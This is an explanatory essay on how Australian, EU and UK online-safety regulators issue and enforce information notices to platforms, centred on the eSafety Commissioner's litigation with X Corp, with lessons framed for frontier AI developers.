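# How regulators compel information from global technology platforms, and what that teaches about frontier AI developers

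## The laws that let regulators demand information from platforms

An information notice is a legally binding order from a regulator to answer questions or hand over records by a deadline. Competition authorities and financial supervisors have long issued such orders. Since 2021, Australia, the European Union and the United Kingdom have given similar powers to the bodies that oversee online platforms: Australia's eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), the European Commission, and Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. These bodies can require a company such as Meta, Google or X to say how it looks for child abuse material, how many moderators it employs, or how its software selects what each user sees. Governments now want comparable answers from frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and can learn from several years of practice under the platform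 laws.

### What a regulator cannot see from outside

Anyone with an account can see what a platform displays, but much less of how it came to be there. A regulator who finds an abusive image cannot tell whether the company scanned for it and missed it, never scanned, or left a user's complaint in a queue. The right remedy depends on which happened. Companies also have a legitimate reason to keep such details private. In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026), X Corp, which owns the former Twitter, asked the Federal Court of Australia to seal its answers to a notice about child sexual exploitation. Justice Wheelahan agreed because publishing them might help offenders understand and evade the detection systems.

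Outsiders cannot see staffing because headcounts, languages and training are recorded in personnel files and in contracts with outsourcing firms. Ranking is even harder to observe because a recommender system, the software that selects and orders posts, gives each user a different feed. One observer sees one sample and can only guess at the rules that produced it.

Many large platforms published transparency reports before any law required them, but they chose what to count and how to define it, and outsiders could not make them answer further questions. The number of posts removed, for example, may rise because moderation improved or because abuse increased, and it doesn't show how much abuse stayed up. eSafety describes the aim of its compulsory reports as "better information about what they are actually doing". The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Report of the Statutory Review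 of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2024) found that platforms' safety initiatives often come too late and only under heavy public pressure, since the companies earn their money by keeping people online. The same is probably true of disclosure, because a company that volunteers a damaging figure gets bad publicity that its silent rivals avoid.

### Five routes to the information

The simplest tool is a one-off notice, a set of questions to one company about one subject. It suits a regulator who already knows roughly what to ask. But the company writes the answers, and the regulator will not ask about problems it does not suspect. The company may also lack the records needed to answer. Australian law requires a company to answer only as far as it is "capable of doing so", but under the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* Ofcom can order a company to "obtain or generate" information, so not keeping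 a figure is a much weaker reason for failing to provide it.

Reports that the law requires at fixed intervals, without a separate demand, show change over time. Under the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, the largest platforms must publish figures at least every six months, including the number of people moderating content in each official EU language, their qualifications, and the accuracy of automated moderation in each language. These figures can show that a platform has very few moderators for Estonian, but not why a threat in Estonian stayed online for a week. A fixed template also has no field for harms that emerged after it was written.

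Audits and inspections let people outside the company examine its records. A DSA auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must explain why if it could not audit any element. If the opinion is not "positive", the platform has one month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to set out how it will carry them out or justify not doing so. Inspections go further, because Commission officials may enter premises, copy records, seal rooms and require explanations of algorithms. In the UK, Ofcom can appoint a "skilled person" to report on a company at the company's expense. These methods can expose gaps between written policy and daily practice, which questionnaires rarely do. They are also slow and expensive, and auditors still depend on the company to tell them where the relevant records are.

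Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers, who have no enforcement role, a way to examine platforms' internal data. The Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator in the country where the platform has its main EU establishment, can require the platform to give vetted researchers access. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern systemic risks in the Union or the measures that platforms take against them. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change to the request on the grounds that it lacks the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, and it must propose an alternative. Researchers may find patterns that officials did not think to ask about, but they are less likely to learn what managers knew, because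 data about users and posts do not include that information.

Finally, a regulator can run its own tests. An investigator may open a test account under an assumed identity, such as a 13-year-old's, and record what the service recommends. This produces direct evidence that does not depend on the company's account, but it covers only a few invented users and does not explain why the service made those recommendations. Section 100 of the UK Act partly addresses these limits by letting Ofcom watch a platform's systems remotely as they operate, or order a test and view the output live. Mondaq's *Ofcom issues final guidance on information gathering powers under Online Safety Act* gives the example of checking what platforms recommend to children. However, the company must get at least seven days' notice, and it runs the demonstration itself.

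### The three statutes compared

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 came first (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021). Its reporting powers cover social media, messaging and gaming services, and a wide range of other websites and apps. The DSA has rules for platforms of every size, but its most prominent rules apply only to the largest (Peers, 2026). These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines. The UK Act covers services of any size that let users share content with each other, as well as search engines and pornography sites.

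| | Australia: Online Safety Act 2021 | EU: Digital Services Act | UK: Online Safety Act 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must answer** | Providers of services to which the Basic Online Safety Expectations apply (ss 49, 56) | Very large platforms and search engines; also businesses and professionals likely to know of a suspected breach, including auditors (Art. 67) | Providers of regulated services, past and present; also anyone who appears to hold the information or to be able to generate it (s 100) |
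| **What the regulator may demand** | A report on how far the provider met the Expectations over a period of 6 to 24 months | Information (Art. 67); data and explanations of algorithms (Art. 40); access to premises and records (Art. 69); access to databases and algorithms, and an order to keep documents (Art. 72) | Any information Ofcom needs for its online safety work, including newly generated information and live viewing of systems and tests (s 100) |
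| **Terms** | At least 28 days; the regulator sets the form; the provider answers as far as it is capable | A "reasonable period"; the Commission states its legal basis and purpose | The demand must be proportionate and give reasons; legally privileged material is exempt; answers must be accurate in all material respects (s 102) |
| **Sanction for silence** | Civil penalty of up to 500 penalty units, at most A$687,500 for X Corp's breach in 2023; formal warning; public statement | Fine of up to 1% of annual income or worldwide turnover, but only after a formal decision (Art. 74); periodic penalty payments | Criminal fine for the provider, and for a named senior manager who failed to take all reasonable steps; civil penalty |
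| **Sanction for falsehood** | General Criminal Code offences of giving false or misleading information or documents | Fine of up to 1% for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even in reply to a simple request | For knowing or reckless falsehood, a fine or up to two years in prison; a named manager can face the same |

Under Article 67 of the EU's DSA, the Commission can ask for information through a "simple request" or a formal decision. A platform can be fined for giving misleading information in reply to a simple request, but not for ignoring the request. To be able to fine a platform for not replying, the Commission must adopt a decision, which the company can challenge before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Article 40 itself requires platforms to give the authorities data and to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms, so a refusal appears to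 fall under the higher ceiling of 6% of turnover that Article 74 sets for breaches of the DSA's main obligations.

Of the three laws, only the British one makes individuals liable for how a company responds. Under section 103, Ofcom can require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure that it complies, and the company must tell that person. If the company then ignores the notice, it commits an offence, and so does the named manager if they did not take all reasonable steps to prevent this. The rule is presumably meant to stop a notice from being passed between a local office and a distant headquarters with nobody answerable for it. These offences apply only to providers of regulated services and their named managers, not to outside firms that receive a notice.

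The regimes also differ in their powers to question people. During an investigation, Ofcom can compel a company's current and former officers and employees to attend an interview (section 106). The Commission can interview only people who consent, except during an inspection, when its officials can question staff on the spot.

Australia's eSafety Commissioner has a power that looks stronger, but it does not cover reports on the Expectations. Under section 199, the Commissioner can summon a person to produce documents or answer questions, under oath if necessary, and a person who refuses can face 12 months in prison. Section 198 limits the summons to four kinds of investigation: cyberbullying of children, intimate images shared without consent, abuse of adults, and illegal or restricted content together with the industry codes that govern it. eSafety could therefore compel a company to report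 on the Expectations and take it to court over gaps in the report, but could not use section 199 to make an executive explain a doubtful answer.

Parliament has since added a separate information power, section 63G, for the rule that keeps under-16s off social media (Federal Register of Legislation, compilation of December 2024). In August 2026 a Senate committee backed a bill that would widen eSafety's powers under that rule, making them comparable to those of Australia's competition and corporate regulators (Jacqueline So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). X objected that the bill would let eSafety demand material about a service that only "may be" subject to the age limit, and argued that coercive powers need a clear statutory trigger.

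### A duty to report and a duty to be safe

A law can require a platform to protect its users or to describe how it protects them, and Australia's Basic Online Safety Expectations (BOSE) show how different these requirements can be. Section 45 of the 2021 Act lets the responsible minister set the Expectations, and section 46 lists the core ones that every set must contain. Providers should take reasonable steps to make their services safe to use, minimise specified harmful material, keep children away from adult content, and give users a clear way to complain. The first full set took effect in 2022. But under section 45(4), the Expectations create no duty enforceable in court. If a provider falls short of them, the only step the Commissioner may take is to publish a statement saying so under section 48.

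The duty to report on the Expectations, by contrast, is enforceable. The Commissioner can demand a one-off report under section 56 or periodic reports under section 49, and eSafety calls both kinds of demand transparency notices. Failure to comply carries a civil penalty, under section 57 for one-off notices and section 50 for periodic ones. As a result, a messaging company that truthfully reports that it does nothing to detect known abuse images has met its reporting duty and broken no enforceable Expectation, while one that scans every upload is liable to a penalty if it leaves blank five questions it could have answered.

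eSafety can enforce only some of its requests for information. Three of the core Expectations are that a provider will reply within 30 days when the Commissioner asks for complaint numbers, how long it took to comply with removal notices, or details of its safety measures. Because these are only Expectations, a company can ignore the requests without penalty. To compel an answer, eSafety has to issue a notice under section 49 or 56.

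Parliament barred the courts from enforcing the Expectations, and the text of the Act suggests a practical reason. The Expectations are broad, they depend on what steps are "reasonable", and a minister can rewrite them after a 30-day consultation, so it would be hard to penalise a company for failing to meet them. It is much easier to prove whether a company answered a particular question, although Justice Wheelahan observed that even the words "capable of doing so" could have produced extensive argument. The Act's removal notices and its industry codes and standards were binding, but pressure to meet the Expectations had to come from disclosure. The Federal Court of Australia accordingly called the reporting requirements "an essential aspect of enforcing those expectations".

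In Britain and the EU, the information powers accompany enforceable safety duties. UK services must assess the risk of illegal content and act on it, and very large platforms in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks. An honest answer to an information notice can therefore become evidence that the company breached its duties. This lets the regulator use the answer for enforcement as well as publish it, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to answer as narrowly as the wording allows. Section 120 of the UK Act reduces this problem slightly. With narrow exceptions, prosecutors cannot use a compelled answer against the person who gave it unless the charge is giving false information. The protection covers only criminal proceedings, so Ofcom can still rely on the answer when it imposes a civil penalty.

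Australia's reviewer concluded in 2024 that the country had fallen behind Britain and the EU, called the Expectations "unenforceable", and recommended a general duty of care. In November 2026, Parliament passed a bill to create one, as So (2026) reported in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*. Every Australian notice discussed in later sections predates that change, when eSafety could penalise a company for failing to answer questions about the Expectations but not for failing to meet them.

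## Writing and serving an information notice

On 22 February 2023, eSafety sent Twitter, Inc. a transparency notice about child sexual exploitation and abuse. The notice, as the Federal Court of Australia later described it, contained 31 questions. Most started with a part requiring a yes, a no or a number, followed by parts requiring an explanation. The questions covered the period from 24 January 2022 to 31 January 2023, and Twitter had 35 days, until 29 March, to reply. eSafety had to settle all of this before sending the notice, along with the legal basis for each question and which company had to answer. Companies have since disputed several of these choices.

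### The legal basis for each question

A regulator usually issues a notice because it is worried about a particular harm. But section 56 of the Australian Act covers only reports on the Expectations, in a "manner and form" that eSafety specifies. X Corp based a legal challenge on that wording.

In March 2024, eSafety sent notices about terrorist and violent extremist material to Google, Meta, WhatsApp, Reddit, Telegram and X (*Australia takes enforcement action against Telegram for serious delay*). X asked the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, now the Administrative Review Tribunal, to review the decision to issue its notice (file 2024/2579). According to eSafety, the main issue was whether the power over "manner and form" allows the Commissioner to ask questions at all, and whether those questions can concern a subtopic such as terrorism. If "manner and form" covered only the layout of a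 report, a company could choose what to say in it, much as in the voluntary transparency reports that the law was meant to improve on.

The Tribunal found that the Commissioner can ask questions, so a company cannot insist on giving a general account of itself instead. But the Commissioner must frame the questions by reference to the Basic Online Safety Expectations, and cannot simply choose a subject and ask anything about it. The Tribunal sent the decision back to eSafety.

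A drafter therefore starts from an Expectation and works towards the harm. The question "What do you do about terrorist videos?" has no visible connection to any Expectation. Most of what a regulator would want to know about terrorist material fits under one of the numbered sections of the ministerial determination that contains the Expectations. The wordings below are illustrations, not eSafety's own.

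| Subject | Expectation it can rest on | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Section 11: minimise specified harmful material, including material that advocates terrorism | What steps did you take in the period to minimise material that advocates terrorism, and which tools did you use to detect it? |
| User reports | Section 13: give users a way to report and complain | How could users in Australia report such material, on each part of the service? |
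| Moderators | Section 14: have terms of use and enforce them | How many people enforced your terms of use against such material? |
| Chatbots | Section 8A: build safety measures into generative AI | Which measures stopped your AI model from producing such material? |

Some subjects are harder to classify. For example, how much a platform earned from advertising beside extremist posts may matter a good deal to the public, but it is not obviously information about a step towards meeting any Expectation.

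eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance* (2025) puts the two elements in the same order. Its notices relate to specific Expectations, and because some of these are very broad, eSafety is likely to ask how a provider's compliance with one of them reduces a particular type of harm. Subtopics therefore seem to survive the ruling, provided that they come second.

The dispute caused a long delay. Henning and Buckley reported in *X looks to clarify power of eSafety, online safety laws* that X also wanted the Federal Court to clarify the notice power while the tribunal case was running. eSafety prepared its report on the other five companies without X's answers. eSafety's *Key Issues Brief* (2026), written for parliamentary hearings that May, mentions that the disputed notice also covered Grok, X's chatbot. Two years after eSafety sent the notice, the brief reported only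 that the Tribunal had returned the decision.

### Period, definitions and form of answer

The reporting period determines which conduct the company must describe. The period in the Twitter notice began the day after the government registered the Expectations, so no question covered a time before they existed. A period can also include a known event. In April 2026 eSafety sent notices to the game providers Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite and Steam covering the year to 20 March 2026. Roblox had introduced age-verified chat in Australia on 3 December 2025, so the year included several months on either side of the change. A single annual total would combine the months before and after, so a drafter who wants to know whether the change helped has to ask for separate figures.

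Periodic notices need particular care with dates. In the example timetable in eSafety's guidance, the third reporting period ends on 3 July 2025 and the fourth begins on 4 June, presumably a mistake for 4 July. In a real notice, the same error would make the company count a month of abuse reports twice.

Definitions matter most for words that seem self-explanatory. eSafety questioned four providers of AI companions (chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner) and found that two, Nomi and Chub, had no dedicated trust and safety staff. That finding depends on what "dedicated" means. An engineer at a small company who spends half the week on abuse reports could count as nobody under one definition and as half a person under another. Unless the notice defines the word, each company will choose the reading that suits it, and the regulator will be comparing figures that measure different things.

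A yes or no answer commits the company to a position, but it can hide a lot of detail. For example, Microsoft told eSafety that it had expanded hash matching to cover images in Outlook email attachments, and images and videos in OneDrive. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. If eSafety had asked only whether Microsoft used hash matching, the answer would have been yes both before and after the expansion. To detect such a change, a regulator has to ask about each product separately, and about images and videos separately.

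Numbers allow comparison, and explanations help readers interpret them. eSafety requires companies to respond using its template. They must answer yes-or-no questions with a yes or no, and when asked for "all" tools or steps, they must include every relevant one. They can add context, but not as a substitute for the answer.

Answers seem to fail where a question asks for an explanation. X admitted in court that it had not properly answered 30 parts of the February 2023 notice, spread across 14 questions. Of these, 21 were lettered (b) or later, so they came after the opening part of the question. eSafety noted in its *Service provider notification in relation to contravention of section 57* (2023) that some boxes were completely blank. A blank is of little use to a regulator because it might mean "none", "we don't know", "this does not apply to us" or "we would rather not tell you". A template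 could prevent blanks by requiring the company to choose one of the first three and give a reason.

### Deadlines and the limit of what a company can answer

Australia's 28-day minimum runs from the notice or from the end of the reporting period. eSafety gave Twitter 35 days to answer its first notice and told it that it could ask for more. In June 2023 eSafety sent X a second notice, about online hate, with a 28-day deadline that it extended twice at X's request, to 57 days. In its *Service provider notification in relation to contravention of section 56(2)* (2024), eSafety found that X had given inaccurate, significantly incomplete or irrelevant information in response to 14 questions, the same number as for the first notice. This is weak evidence, from two notices to one company on different subjects, that a longer deadline is not enough to produce a good answer.

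Some limit like Australia's "capable of doing so" is necessary, because a court cannot fairly penalise a company for withholding a figure that nobody could produce. But it is not obvious where "capable" ends. Suppose eSafety asks how long moderators took to act on reports from Australia of child abuse material. The company may have the figure on a dashboard. It may have the raw logs but no program to extract the Australian reports, and an engineer would need three weeks to write one. Or it may have deleted the logs after 90 days. The company is clearly capable in the first case and not in the third, but its lawyers could argue about the second for a long time. They would know how the company stores its data, and the regulator would not.

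In the Twitter case, eSafety dealt with this problem by asking again. It sent follow-up questions on 6 April 2023, and X answered them on 5 May. eSafety concluded from many of those answers that X had held the information all along and could have provided it the first time. Follow-up questions are an easy and effective way to prove that a company could have answered, but a company that ignores them gives the regulator less evidence against it than one that cooperates late. Timing also matters, because the court's declaration concerned what X could have answered by 29 March. A company in the same position might argue that it assembled the data only in April.

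A notice can leave less room for argument by first asking whether the company records the figure, in which system and since when, and only then asking for the figure. A company that claims not to hold the data has then made a specific statement, with legal consequences if it is false. If a company neither collects the information nor can obtain it, eSafety expects it to provide relevant alternative data, and to check first with eSafety that the alternative is acceptable. A company that thinks a question is irrelevant to its service must also raise this with eSafety before it replies, rather than leave the question out.

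Periodic notices help as well. The eight companies that received them in July 2024 must answer the same questions every six months for two years. A company might not have a figure in the first round, but by the second it has had six months' warning that eSafety wants it.

### Ofcom's notice to 4chan

Ofcom's *Final legal notice requiring the provision of specified information under Section 100* (2025), its second notice to the message board 4chan, is very different. Its two questions take up less than one of its 15 pages. Ofcom asked for the site's worldwide revenue in its latest complete accounting year, and for an explanation of the calculation, broken down by source and supported by financial statements. It sent the notice on 16 June 2025 and set a deadline of 11 am on 1 July, 15 days later.

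The notices differ in length because they had different purposes. eSafety wanted a broad picture of how Twitter dealt with child abuse, to compare with other companies' answers. Ofcom was already investigating 4chan and needed one figure to calculate a possible fine, as it explained on the first page of its notice. UK law requires Ofcom to give such reasons, which makes irrelevant questions easier to spot. The reasons also limit what Ofcom can do with the answer. To use the information in an investigation or publication with a different purpose, Ofcom will generally send another notice asking for it again.

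Ofcom uses most of the remaining pages to rule out excuses. A table defines eight terms, including "Qualifying Worldwide Revenue", and Ofcom warns that it will judge the answers against those definitions. The drafting is still imperfect, because the table defines "you" as a website, 4chan.org, while Ofcom addressed the letter to a company, 4chan Community Support LLC.

Ofcom's guidance on missing information is the most useful part for other regulators. A company that does not hold the information Ofcom wants must explain why and describe the searches it made. It should provide the closest alternative or, for a number, an estimate and the basis for it. It must ask other companies in its group, but Ofcom does not expect it to collect information from unrelated third parties. The company remains responsible for records that contractors hold on its behalf, which is important because the industry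 outsources so much moderation. Ofcom also expects a senior manager to approve the response.

These instructions let Ofcom check a company's claim that it doesn't have the information. They would improve an Australian notice too, although the words "capable of doing so" would still limit what eSafety could enforce. They work only if the company accepts the regulator's authority to ask, which 4chan did not.

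### Reaching the right company

A notice binds only the legal entity that has to answer it, and a platform's brand name may not reveal which entity that is. eSafety addressed its February 2023 notice correctly, to Twitter, Inc. Three weeks later, and two weeks before the answers were due, Twitter merged into X Corp and ceased to exist. X Corp asked the Federal Court to declare that it did not have to respond. In *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (2024), Justice Wheelahan explained that the court had to look to foreign law to decide what had become of a foreign corporation. X lost, but the argument delayed the penalty case for a long time. A fresh notice to X Corp would have meant a new deadline at least 28 days away, which in hindsight would have been a shorter delay.

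Telegram raised a more basic objection to eSafety's March 2024 notice, which was addressed to Telegram FZ-LLC. The company answered 160 days late. When eSafety fined it A$957,780, it went to the Federal Court and argued that it was not the "provider" of Telegram Messenger and that eSafety had never properly "given" it the notice. It also told the court that it had not received eSafety's correspondence, according to *Telegram isn't a social-media provider, messaging company tells Australia court* (Panichi, 2025). By then it had answered the questions. eSafety later announced that Telegram had dropped the case, so the court never decided whether the notice had gone to the right company.

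Ofcom's notice to 4chan shows how makeshift delivery can be. The notice begins "Dear Sir / Madam", and Ofcom emailed it with copies to the site's advertising, press and business development addresses, probably because it didn't have the name of a responsible person.

Australia's 2024 statutory review addressed these problems in recommendations 43 and 44, which deal with local presence and contact points. A local office gives the regulator somewhere to deliver a notice and makes a penalty easier to collect. A registered contact point is much cheaper for a small foreign company, and it makes it hard for the company to argue that nobody saw an emailed notice. Neither measure identifies which company in a group is the provider, unless the law also requires the group to declare it. The EU's DSA already requires services to name a contact point for the authorities, and those with no establishment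 in the EU must also appoint a legal representative there.

A company may also leave the country after the regulator approaches it. Chub AI withdrew its service from Australia on 1 October 2025, while eSafety was in contact with it about protecting children. eSafety pursued the notice anyway, because the process had already begun and Chub could come back.

### The burden on companies and on the regulator

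Companies can reasonably argue that these notices take a lot of work to answer. When X and eSafety agreed on a penalty for the February 2023 breach, they jointly told the court that the response had required significant time and resources, because the information was sensitive and because of how X stored its data. Justice Wheelahan accepted this as a mitigating factor. The notice was also the first of its kind that Twitter had received, and nobody there had filled in the template before.

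The demands also accumulate. X received notices on three subjects in about 13 months. Google, Meta and WhatsApp received the terrorism notice in March 2024 and the first of their periodic notices that July. By April 2026, eSafety had also issued 27 notices to ten platforms to check compliance with Australia's minimum age for social media. The largest platforms must publish separate figures in Europe, with different definitions and dates. Much of this work falls on the people who know how the safety systems operate, which leaves them less time to run those systems.

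eSafety replies that it takes account of what companies already publish, what they report through international schemes and what they tell it under other Australian rules. A company can also reuse its answers to a notice when it prepares a report under an industry code. eSafety argues that questions about specific harms reduce the work, since the alternative would be to ask for everything a company does under a very broad Expectation. What it will not normally do is accept the same information voluntarily once it has decided that a notice is appropriate, because it could not enforce a voluntary answer.

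The companies have less reason to object to a national regulator writing its own reporting format because they did not use a shared international one. Before eSafety issued the March 2024 notices, all six recipients could have described their measures against terrorist material through a voluntary system run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. Henning and Buckley reported that none did.

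Ofcom may let companies comment on a draft notice, and it can ask for easily available information first and the rest later. Once it sets a deadline, it generally extends it only for a good reason, such as technical difficulties or the unexpected absence of a key employee. Staggered deadlines seem a better way to reduce the burden on companies than a single long deadline, because the regulator can start reading while the company's engineers are still extracting data. Shared definitions across countries would probably help more than either, since a company could then count something once and report the same figure to several regulators.

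Notices also create a lot of work for the regulator, which must read every answer, notice what is missing, write follow-up questions and compare the results. eSafety considers about four recipients appropriate for a round of one-off notices, because a larger number delays its review and published report. It had sent the March 2024 notices to six. Even four companies answering 31 questions each, most of them in several parts, return well over a hundred answers to check. Drafters therefore have a practical reason to cut any question whose answer nobody plans to use.

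## Enforcing a notice in court: eSafety against X Corp

eSafety's list of its legal proceedings, updated in July 2026, includes only one case in which it asked a court to penalise a company over a transparency notice. The case concerned the February 2023 notice to Twitter. X Corp, which had absorbed Twitter, spent almost two years arguing that it never had to answer. It lost twice, and in May 2026 it admitted that its answers had been deficient.

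### From the draft notice to the courtroom

On 13 February 2023, eSafety sent Twitter, Inc. a draft of the notice and asked whether it had the right company. Twitter confirmed this three days later and told eSafety to send the notice to Justin Quill of the law firm Thomson Geer. Quill received the final version by email on 22 February. On 15 March, Twitter merged into X Corp, a Nevada company with the same ultimate owners. The correspondence, which Justice Wheelahan set out in his 2024 judgment, shows that the merger made little difference at first. When Quill delivered the report on 29 March, the day it was due, his covering letter still called it the response of Twitter, Inc.

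The letter said that in some areas "data is not available or is impacted by other limitations", and that follow-up was welcome. eSafety reviewed the report for eight days and on 6 April sent a table of further questions, asking the company to clarify some answers, supply missing ones, and give specific reasons wherever it could not answer. On 20 April, Thomson Geer asked for more time and told eSafety about the merger. The firm wrote that all of Twitter's assets and liabilities had passed to X Corp "by operation of law". eSafety agreed to the extra time, and X Corp sent its supplementary answers on 5 May.

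From July to October, eSafety and X corresponded about the summary of X's answers that eSafety planned to publish. On 3 October, X received an infringement notice. (eSafety's later press release dates it to September.) An infringement notice lets a company avoid a penalty case by paying a fixed sum, without admitting anything. This one was for A$610,500, made up of 37 daily penalties of A$16,500 for the time between the deadline and X's supplementary answers.

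On 15 October, X asked eSafety to withdraw the notice, replace it with a formal warning, or cut the penalty to A$16,500. X acknowledged its "obligation to comply" with transparency notices and insisted it had done so as far as it could. eSafety later told the court that X had still not cited the merger as an excuse.

eSafety refused all three requests and gave X until 10 November to pay. On that day X sued instead, asking the Federal Court to declare that it had never had to respond and that the infringement notice was invalid. eSafety started its own civil penalty case on 21 December. eSafety wanted the court to hear the two cases in tandem to avoid delay, but the penalty case ended up waiting until X's challenge was over.

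### The merger argument

Section 56 of the Online Safety Act lets the Commissioner give a notice to the "provider" of a service, and section 57 requires a "person" to comply with it. X's main argument was that the provider and the person had to be the same company. eSafety had given its notice to Twitter, which no longer existed when the report was due, and had never given one to X Corp. X also argued that answering a notice takes work and has a deadline, so Parliament must have intended the duty to fall on the company that received the notice.

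eSafety's lawyers replied that X Corp had "swallowed the assets and liabilities" of Twitter, according to Capital Brief's *X responsible for Twitter's compliance, regulator argues*.

Justice Wheelahan did not think the Act alone could settle the question. Both companies were foreign, and an Australian statute of 1989 refers any question about a foreign corporation's "status" to the law of the place where it was incorporated. Status includes the liabilities a company takes on when it succeeds another, as Britain's House of Lords held in the 1950s in a case about a Greek bank. The judge therefore had to determine whether Twitter's obligations had become X Corp's under American law.

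eSafety wanted him to apply the law of Delaware, Twitter's home state. Delaware's merger statute makes the surviving company subject to the "restrictions, disabilities and duties" of the one it absorbs, which would have suited eSafety well. But the judge agreed with X that Nevada law applied, because X Corp was the company before the court. Nevada's statute says only that the surviving company "has all of the liabilities" of the others. The case now turned on whether a duty to answer an Australian regulator's questions was one of Twitter's "liabilities".

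X and eSafety each called an American lawyer as an expert. Scott Bogatz, who practises in Las Vegas, testified for X that a liability is something a company has to pay. He relied on a definition in a Nevada insurance statute and on the state's gambling rules, under which a merger does not automatically transfer a casino licence. He reasoned that a merger should not transfer a regulatory duty either. Alexander Pyle, a mergers lawyer from Boston, testified for eSafety that "liability" covers any legal responsibility. He said that in more than 30 years he had never seen anyone argue that only monetary obligations survive a merger. If that were the rule, he said, companies would use mergers to escape regulators' investigations.

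The judge preferred Pyle's evidence. An insurance statute naturally uses "liability" to mean money, and he saw no reason why casino licensing should affect a general merger law that Nevada had drafted from a national model. Bogatz had also accepted that an injunction against the old company would bind the new one, which is hard to reconcile with his definition, since an injunction is not a debt. The statute's history also supported Pyle's reading. An older Nevada law had used almost the same words as Delaware's. The legislature seems to have replaced them in the 1990s to shorten and modernise the text, and there is no sign that it wanted to change what a merger does. The statute also ends only the "separate existence" of the absorbed company, so Twitter had become part of X Corp, along with its obligations. On 4 October 2024, the judge dismissed X's case.

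X appealed to the Full Court, a larger bench of the same court, which heard the case in March 2025. X's barrister, Bret Walker, argued again that Twitter had "ceased to exist", according to The Nightly's *Elon Musk's X Corp loses Australian legal fight against eSafety Commissioner*. On 31 July the Full Court rejected every ground of appeal. The judges saw "no substantive merit" in the appeal and found no error affecting the factual findings, according to Startup Daily's *Elon Musk's attempt to avoid a $610,500 Australian fine over Twitter's failures*. Those findings included the meaning of the Nevada statute, because Australian courts treat foreign law as a fact that the parties must prove.

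For the same reason, the victory may be narrower than eSafety suggested. In eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal*, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant took the ruling to confirm that Australian obligations still apply "regardless of a foreign company's merger with another foreign company". But the courts decided only what Nevada law does. If the surviving company in another merger were from Ireland or the Cayman Islands, eSafety might have to prove the merger law there, with new experts. It would often win, since other places have similar rules, including New Zealand and Ontario, which Justice Wheelahan mentioned. Parliament could remove the need to prove foreign law by amending the Act to require whoever takes over a service to answer any notice already given to its provider.

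### If X had won

Success for X would have ended the penalty case, because no company would have been answerable for the gaps in the report.

A new notice might not have solved the problem. X Corp became the provider only on 15 March 2023, six weeks after the reporting period ended. If "provider" meant only the company that ran the service at the time, as X's argument implied, a new notice could have covered X Corp's conduct but not Twitter's. eSafety might then have had no way to compel answers about 2022, the year Elon Musk bought Twitter.

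If X had won, other platforms would also have learned an easy way to avoid a notice. A Nevada merger needs an agreement between the companies and some filings, but no approval from a court or regulator. Platforms have at least 28 days to answer a notice, which may be long enough to merge one company into another with the same owners. Inman Grant warned of a "concerning precedent", according to AAP's *X Corp loses court challenge over child abuse notice*. X's lawyers asked the court not to interpret the Act with "abusive phoenixing" in mind, which means closing a company to shed its obligations and carrying on under another name. The judgment contains no evidence that X merged for this purpose, and X's lawyers had written in April 2023 that Twitter's liabilities had passed to X.

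eSafety tried to make use of that letter. It submitted in writing that X had presented itself as the right company to respond and that eSafety had relied on this. It did not develop the point at the hearing, so the court did not decide whether a company can go back on such a statement.

### The deadline and the missing place

X had two fallback arguments. The first was that eSafety had extended the deadline to 5 May, which would mean the supplementary answers were on time. eSafety's emails gave this some support. On 6 April eSafety offered X "another opportunity" to respond, and on 26 April it wrote that the Commissioner had "decided to grant an extension".

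Justice Wheelahan rejected the argument because eSafety's first email treated the response as already complete and asked for reasons that would help it "assess Twitter's compliance". The extension applied only to the follow-up questions. He added that eSafety had no power under the Act to set a deadline for those questions, and had only asked for answers by a convenient date. It seems to follow that a company can ignore a deficiency letter without committing a separate breach, and that only the original notice creates legal pressure to reply. A regulator would be wise to state in every such letter that the original deadline has passed and that the letter does not extend it. eSafety had not done so, and had to argue in court about what its emails meant.

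X also argued that the infringement notice did not state the place of the alleged breach, which the law requires. eSafety replied that the place was the report itself. The judge disagreed and found the notice defective, but upheld it because the omission could not have harmed X.

### The admissions and the agreed penalty

After losing its appeal, X settled. The parties filed a statement of agreed facts on 1 May 2026, and Justice Wheelahan heard the penalty case and decided it on 21 May. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment, X had given no response to five of the 30 deficient items, numbered 14(b), 14(e), 19(a), 26 and 26(a), and had answered the rest only in part. X admitted that it could have done better on all 30 by the original deadline. That number matches the count in eSafety's *Service provider notification to X Corp* (2023), so the litigation does not appear to have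 narrowed the complaint.

The judgment identifies these items by number without giving their wording, and the court kept X's answers confidential. The best public guide to what the items covered is eSafety's *Second set of tech giants falling short in tackling child sexual exploitation*, from October 2023, when Google received a formal warning over the same round of notices. It lists X's tools for detecting abuse material and the number of its safety staff among the subjects that X had failed to address properly.

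The court declared that X had broken the law and ordered it to pay A$650,000, close to the statutory maximum. X also agreed to contribute A$100,000 to eSafety's costs across the three related cases. Startup Daily had expected those costs to far exceed the original fine. If it was right, eSafety paid most of them itself.

X could have ended the dispute in November 2023 by paying A$610,500 without admitting anything. Instead, it ended up having to pay A$750,000 and its own legal bills, with a public declaration against it. This left X worse off financially, but the difference is small for a company of its size, and X delayed the penalty by two and a half years.

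A judge does not have to accept a penalty that the parties have agreed on. Justice Wheelahan explained that he had to be satisfied the penalty was appropriate. He added that a range of amounts might be appropriate, and that courts should generally approve an agreed penalty within that range. Other companies are more likely to admit a breach if they can predict the penalty.

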